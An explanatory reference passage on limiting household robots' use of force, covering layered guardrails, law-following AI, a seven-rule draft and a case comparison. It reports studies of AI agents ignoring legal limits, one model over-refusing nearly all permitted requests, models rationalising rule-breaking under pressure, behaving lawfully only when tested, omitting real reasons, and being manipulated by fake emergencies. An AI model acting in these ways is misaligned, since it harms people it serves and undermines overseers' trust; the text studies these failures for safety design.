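A robot can refuse every bad order and still hurt someone by falling on them or gripping too hard. Smooth, controlled movement also doesn't prevent it from carrying out a bad order. In Grover's experiment, separate safety software limited how far and fast the arm could move, but a slow, controlled movement can still put a knife among a child's toys.

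Developers therefore combine several safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which a model reasons about safety before acting, while simpler systems underneath handle dangers such as collisions. The simpler systems matter because models often misjudge what a robot's body can do. Jindal and colleagues gave models a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked them to point to objects it could handle safely. Depending on the model, 39% to 75% of the answers broke those limits.

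A robot's design can make its mistakes less harmful. 1X covers Neo in a soft polymer lattice, encloses its joints so they can't pinch fingers, and uses motors and tendons designed for low-energy movement. The company also lists a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, which engineers calculate from how sharply a head accelerates in an impact. American car safety rules allow up to 700. But the specification doesn't include the impact speed, and Neo's hands can move at 8 metres per second.

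Neo weighs about 30 kg and walks at 1.4 metres per second. In the spring model used earlier for pushes, an unpadded Neo walking with its full weight into a 75 kg man who was free to move would exert a peak force of about 1,020 newtons on his chest. To stay within the 280-newton limit for industrial robots, the padding, the robot's joints and his chest would together have to give way by about 15 cm. Padding and flexible joints would reduce the force, but Neo would probably still have to slow down near people.

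The simplest precaution is for a robot to stop near people. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts when a person comes close and continues only once the area is clear. Google also released ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether the model refuses unsafe commands and asks a human for help. Halting near people would protect a child who wandered up to a robot folding towels, and might have prevented several of the injuries at robot shows. It would also prevent the robot from serving as a bodyguard, because a burglar could stop it by walking up to it.

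## How should a robot's written rules state the limits?

A developer has to write down how much force a robot may use, on whom and when, if they want it to do more than halt whenever someone comes near.

### Four designs

The simplest rule is never to use force on a person. The robot could still film, speak, sound an alarm and call the police. Developers could test the rule easily, since any forceful contact would count as a failure, and the robot would not break a delivery driver's wrist after mistaking him for a burglar. But if a guest were choking the owner's brother, the robot could only call for help, even if the brother would die before it arrived.

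A robot that may only block and shield can use its main advantage over a human helper, which is that a blow can't injure it. Its mistakes also do little harm. If it steps between two friends rehearsing a fight scene, it only interrupts the rehearsal. But it can't get between people who are already grappling, and it may accidentally block a victim's only way out.

Under a graded-force design, the robot applies the legal tests for human defenders and uses as much force as those tests allow. The law lets a human helper break an attacker's arm to save a life, and it seems wrong for a victim to die because the helper is a machine. In the worst case, the robot mistakes the victim for the attacker and breaks the victim's arm. AI models that watch video still often confuse the two. Sinclair suggests strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for lethal errors by autonomous police robots.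 A similar rule for homes would make it easier for the victim to get compensation, but it would not undo the injury.

A robot could also wait for a person to approve the force at that moment. This fits the law best, because only people can claim a legal justification for using force, and someone who has seen the intruder can answer for the decision. It fails if everyone is asleep or if the only person awake is a victim who can't speak. It fails even more badly if the robot asks the attacker for permission to intervene, such as a man who is choking his wife.

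### Telling a robot to obey the law

A developer could try to avoid this choice by telling the robot to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even if the people they work for order them to. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read statutes and judgments directly.

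This works well for an order to beat up a guest. It gives less guidance on rescuing the brother, because self-defence law mostly permits force without requiring it. A robot will rarely put its owner in breach of the law by never touching anyone, or by hurting an attacker when nothing milder would work. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls compliance with the law a lower bound for AI systems, to which developers can add other requirements. The law therefore sets the most force a robot may use, and the developer still has to decide whether to allow all of it.

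It is also unclear which law a robot could obey. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law to telling a cow to do so, because the law places duties only on persons. *Law-Following AI* proposes new laws that would impose duties directly on AI agents. Kolt and colleagues describe an option that needs no legislation, in which the AI follows the rules that would bind a human in its position. That would be too generous for a guard robot, because the rules for humans make allowances for fear and the risk of injury. A better standard is what the rules would allow a calm helper whom nobody can injure.

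Tests also show that AI agents often ignore legal limits unless their instructions include them. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, asked six agents to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit automated copying. Given a plain request, five of the six almost never declined, and the sixth declined 11% of the time. When the researchers added each site's rules to the request, three of the models followed them more than 70% of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found a similar tendency to put the task ahead of the law. Unlawful copying is much less serious than breaking a wrist, and models may be more careful about causing injuries. But the results support giving a robot specific rules rather than a general instruction to be lawful.

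Refusing everything doesn't solve the problem either. When Imperial and colleagues told the agents to ignore the sites' rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.7% of the time, but it also refused 98.5% of requests for sites that did not prohibit copying. It seems to have reacted to the request's wording without checking what each site allowed. A robot with the same habit might refuse to pull a strangler's hands away because the request sounded violent.

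A robot's rules should state limits as plain commands, such as "never hit anyone", without discussing what a lawsuit would cost. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation in their instructions required certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the regulation was a plain command, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed only 34% of the time. The model seems to have treated the fine as a possible expense instead of treating the regulation as a prohibition.

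Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises two deeper objections. First, an AI may follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, and understanding that purpose takes the kind of moral judgement that law was supposed to replace. Second, an AI may behave lawfully only when it detects that someone is testing it. Careful wording can reduce the first problem. The second requires monitoring robots after they are sold and setting limits that still work when the model misbehaves.

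### A fixed rule or "reasonable force"?

A limit can be written as a fixed rule, such as "never hit anyone", or as a standard, such as "use only reasonable force". A standard can fit each case, but people may learn what it required only when a court decides afterwards. Legislators accept this for human defenders because nobody can list every emergency in advance and a jury can consider what the defender saw and felt. A robot's developer, however, has to decide what the robot may do before selling it. A fixed rule is also much easier to test, because the developer can run the robot through thousands of staged scenes and count how often it hits someone.

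A robot could try to apply the standard itself by predicting what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this option, and would require an AI to ignore the possibility that it might bribe a judge or hide evidence. But even a lawyer could not predict some decisions about force. In the German blackmail case, for example, the federal prosecutor was unconvinced by the reasoning that the court later adopted. A robot may also have only a second to decide.

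One encouraging study, described in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), found that language models judged negligence much as people do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Relying on common practice is little help with guard robots, because so few people own one that no common practice exists yet.

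A standard also leaves more room for prejudice. The workshop report gives the example of an AI that learns that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuses orders from men that it would accept from women. Similarly, a robot that had to decide who was reasonably suspicious might grab men more readily than women. A rule that depends on a visible attack reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

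The most practical solution is probably to set the outer limits with fixed rules and, within them, have the robot follow the ordinary standard of using no more force than it needs.

### Why the rules may be stricter than the law

A developer who writes a rule for a million robots can predict that they will mistake visitors for attackers thousands of times, whereas a householder who makes that mistake makes it once, usually in fear.

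Suppose each robot meets two unfamiliar visitors a week, and 1 visitor in 50,000 is a violent burglar, the rough figure used earlier. A million robots would meet about 100 million visitors a year, including about 2,000 violent burglars. If the robots grabbed only 1 in 10,000 harmless visitors, they would grab about 10,000 harmless people a year, or five for every violent burglar they met. The developer would know roughly how many of these mistakes to expect, though nobody could tell in advance who would be grabbed.

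A robot that reacts only to visible attacks should make far fewer mistakes than one that tries to guess who is dangerous. The rules should therefore depend on what people do, such as raising a knife over someone, not on whether they look like burglars.

Stricter rules also lead to deaths if they forbid a blow that would have saved someone. Nobody has measured how many, but the number is probably small, because most burglars who meet residents are not violent, most violent ones are unarmed, and shielding would stop some of the rest. The argument for strict rules would weaken if robots learned to identify attackers much more reliably than they do now.

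### A draft

The seven rules below are this reference's own proposal. No developer, court or standards body has adopted them. They are listed in order of priority, so if two conflict, the earlier one applies.

1. Never use deadly force. Do not hit or kick anyone, use a weapon on them, press on their head, neck or chest, or push them where they could fall badly.
2. Refuse any order to go beyond these rules, whoever gives it and whatever the reason. No setting may switch a rule off.
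3. Keep out of the way of police, firefighters and paramedics. If it is unclear who they are, call the police to check, and until there is an answer step in only if someone is being injured.
4. Never use force on a person to protect property or the robot. Standing still in a doorway is fine if the person can leave another way.
5. Before touching anyone, speak to them, call for help and move back, unless someone would be injured in the meantime.
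6. Shield people from injury. Step between them and the danger, and take the blows. If that cannot prevent an injury that is happening or about to happen, hold the attacker's arm or loosen their grip. Move a child, or someone who has not noticed a danger, out of its way. Let go as soon as the danger is over, the person falls or has trouble breathing, or it is no longer clear who is attacking whom.
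7. Record every use of force and what led to it. Keep the record where the owner cannot delete it, and give a copy to the person whom the robot touched if they ask.

The ban on deadly force comes first because nobody can undo a death. It is stricter than the law, which generally permits deadly force against a threat of death. The rule states the general ban and also lists particular acts, because a robot that had learned only not to hit people might push someone down the stairs.

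The duty to refuse orders follows from the principle that owners may not use a robot to do what they may not do themselves. This duty is the part of the draft closest to law-following AI. But it also makes the robot refuse some lawful orders, such as an order to hold a burglar for the police, because the robot can rarely check whether what it has been told is true.

Nobody may fight off lawful force, so the robot must not obstruct the police. Under the draft, it yields to recognisable officers even if they have come to the wrong address, since a court can deal with the mistake later.

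The draft's rule on property is stricter than the law by the widest margin. Hawaii law, for example, permits moderate force against a thief who ignores a request to stop. The draft is stricter because an owner can usually replace a stolen television, and the robot's video may help to recover it. The draft also follows Zhu and colleagues in putting people's safety before the robot's own, though the robot may still shield a child from an attacker.

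Hawaii's duty to ask first applies only to the defence of property, and most American states impose no general duty to retreat. But the draft requires the robot to warn and move back whenever there is time, because it has no life to risk by waiting.

The legal basis for shielding is the law of defending others or, for a resident's child, the parent's permission. The draft includes that law's requirements of necessity and imminence. It is stricter than the law in always requiring the robot to let go if it loses track of who is attacking, even when a human helper might reasonably hold on. The draft does not cover residents with dementia or people attempting suicide, whose care needs separate rules that their families and doctors help to write.

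The draft requires a record of the force a robot uses, although ordinary self-defence law does not require people to record theirs. It does so because the record can help an owner whose robot acted properly as much as a visitor whom the robot injured. The owner must not have sole control of the record, since the owner may have given the illegal order.

### Six cases

The table compares what a robot would probably do under each design and under the draft.

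| Case | No force | Block and shield | Graded force | Human approval | Draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief carries out a television | Films him and calls the police | Stands in his way | Asks him to stop, then grabs him | Grabs him if the owner agrees | Asks him to stop, films him, calls the police and lets him leave |
| A man attacks the owner with a knife | Calls for help | Steps between them if there is room | Uses all necessary force on the person it takes for the attacker | Helps if the owner can still speak | Steps between them or holds the knife arm, but never hits him |
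| A drunk neighbour comes in at the wrong door | Talks to him | Blocks the hallway | May become rougher when he ignores it | Depends on how frightened the owner is | Talks to him and wakes the owner |
| A toddler reaches for a hot stove | Shouts and turns the stove off | Steps in between | May do nothing, because nobody is attacking | Waits for a parent | Steps in between or moves the child's hand away |
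| Police enter unannounced | Keeps away | May get in their way | May fight them as intruders | May fight them if the owner panics | Keeps away and calls to check who they are |
| The owner orders it to hold a guest | Refuses | Refuses | Has to judge the owner's story | Holds the guest | Refuses |

The graded-force robot performs best in the knife case, provided that it identifies the right person, and worst in the police case. It may also fail to protect the toddler if its developer copied only the law of self-defence, which requires an attack. Requiring human approval works badly in the toddler case, because the child may touch the stove before a parent can answer, and in the guest case, because the person who approves the force is the one abusing it.

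The draft gives its worst result in the knife attack. If the attacker is too strong for the robot to hold and the robot has no room to step between attacker and owner, the owner may die, even though a blow to the attacker's head would have been lawful and might have stopped the attack. An owner who knew this might reasonably prefer a different robot. The draft still forbids the blow because a rule allowing it would let a million robots hit people on the head, including owners who had picked up a kitchen knife to defend themselves.

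The draft lets a thief keep a television that a human could lawfully have pulled out of his arms. This loss is smaller than it seems, because a struggle over a heavy television on the doorstep could make him fall down the steps. But if burglars learn that these robots never grab anyone, some may stop fearing them. The robot would then deter burglars only if its footage often led to arrests.

The drunk neighbour is a problem only if he stumbles towards the owner with an arm out, because the robot might then mistake him for an attacker and take hold of his arm. This would be a wrongful use of force, but his worst injury would probably be a bruise.

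A robot that hurries to the stove could knock over a pan of boiling water. Turning off the stove early or using a guard rail to keep a child away is safer.

The rule about police works poorly when officers wear plain clothes. If they wrestle the owner to the floor, the robot may conclude that someone is being injured and interfere with a lawful arrest. The rule also works poorly when robbers wear convincing police uniforms, because the robot may take them for real officers and not intervene.

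Finally, the guest may have punched someone a minute ago and be about to leave. Some legal systems would let the owner hold him for the police, but the robot refuses to do it. Its recording of his face can help the police identify him, and the same refusal prevents an owner from using the robot to imprison someone for no good reason.

### When the law changes at the border

German law permits more force to protect property than English law does, and American states differ. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could work out which law applies from its location, information about its user and an up-to-date database of local law. They add that the location of other people the system affects can complicate the answer.

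Working out which law applies should be easier for a household robot than for an AI agent on the internet, because the robot and the person it touches are in the same place. A teleoperator in another country could still complicate this. Owners could also falsify the robot's location if that would let it use more force.

The draft avoids much of the problem by staying below what most legal systems allow. A robot that never uses force to protect property can follow the same rule in Texas and England. Some differences would remain, such as how long privacy laws let an owner keep recordings of visitors. A ban on robots that restrain people, like the one proposed in Massachusetts, would also forbid some of what the shielding rule allows. The developer could handle these differences by making the rules stricter in particular places. If a location setting could only reduce the force available, owners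 would have no reason to fake their location to get more.

Limits on force are easier to test and harder to evade if the same minimum standard of restraint applies everywhere. For most household tasks, it makes sense to fit the rules to local law and customs, as Sermanet and colleagues suggest.

### When the emergency is fake

An owner who wants the robot to hold a guest could shout that the guest has a knife. Language models are vulnerable to this kind of pressure. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, many models stopped following a purchasing rule when an employee mentioned a deadline or a tight budget, or claimed the authority to make an exception.

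The draft's second rule requires the robot to refuse whatever the reason, but the robot might fail to follow that instruction too. A better protection is to limit what the robot does on someone's word alone. If someone shouts for help, the robot should come closer, call the police and perhaps step between the people. It should take hold of someone only if it detects an attack itself. A liar could then make the robot stand in someone's way, but that does little harm.

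This will fail some victims who tell the truth about things a camera can't see. For example, a man may be pressing a knife, hidden under a coat, against a woman's back. If she manages to shout, the robot will call for help and try to get between them, but it won't grab his arm until the knife is visible, which may be too late.

An owner can also trick the robot into thinking a guest started a fight. He might punch the guest in a room without cameras and then run into the hallway, where the robot sees only the guest hitting back. As in a fight between relatives, the robot should stand between them if it can, and if it is holding one of them, it should let go as soon as the other attacks.

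Records can help expose such tricks afterwards. Okamoto and colleagues found that in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and then justified breaking it. A robot that saved its reasoning would often leave similar evidence. Investigators would need the video as well, because the model didn't mention the regulation in the other 4% of violations, and Hernandez Delgado warns that some models may leave out the real reasons for what they do.

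### In the model's instructions or in the motors?

A limit can be written into the instructions of the AI model that decides what the robot does, or into the motor controller, the simpler software that turns those decisions into joint movements. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that neither is enough alone. If the limit is only in the model and someone tricks the model, nothing stops the motors from carrying out a dangerous command. A controller can cap speed and force, but it can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Kim and colleagues therefore propose one check on the robot's plans and another on its movements.

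The draft would need both rules that the model applies and limits that the controller enforces. Only a model that can interpret the scene can determine whether a man is stealing a television, whether the people at the door are police, or whether an attack is over. The controller can limit how fast an arm moves near a person and how hard a hand closes. Those limits still apply when a teleoperator takes over from the model.

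*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a way to pair a large model with a small module that chooses the robot's final movement. The large model reads the camera images and the task, and passes a compact summary to the small module, which combines it with measurements such as the distance to nearby objects. Engineers can't mathematically verify a large model with current tools, but the small module is meant to be simple enough to verify. They could then prove that the arm slows down whenever something is within half a metre, but not that a person within that distance is an attacker.

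The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Large models can turn a sentence such as "don't touch the child" into limits on movement, but only the low-level controls can guarantee that the robot keeps to those limits once it is touching something.

The layers also have to work together. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that one part of a system can silently undo a guarantee made by another. A force limit therefore has to cover the robot's whole body. Otherwise, the model may correctly decide to hold an attacker's wrist and the controller may limit the hand's force, while the robot leans forward and presses him against the wall with much of its 70 kg.

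The hardest question is how high to set the cap. The worker-safety limit for sustained force on the lower arm is 160 newtons, but many men can grip with more than 400. A robot that can never exceed 160 newtons might be unable to loosen a strangler's hands. A developer could set a low cap for ordinary work and a higher one for rescues, with an absolute maximum that no software can change. But the model would then have to detect when a rescue is under way, and an owner might trick it.

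The developer can make a mistaken switch to the higher cap less dangerous by allowing that cap for only a few seconds at a time, and only on hands and forearms. Restricting it to those body parts depends on the cameras, because the robot can't easily distinguish a forearm from a child's neck using a force sensor in its fingers.
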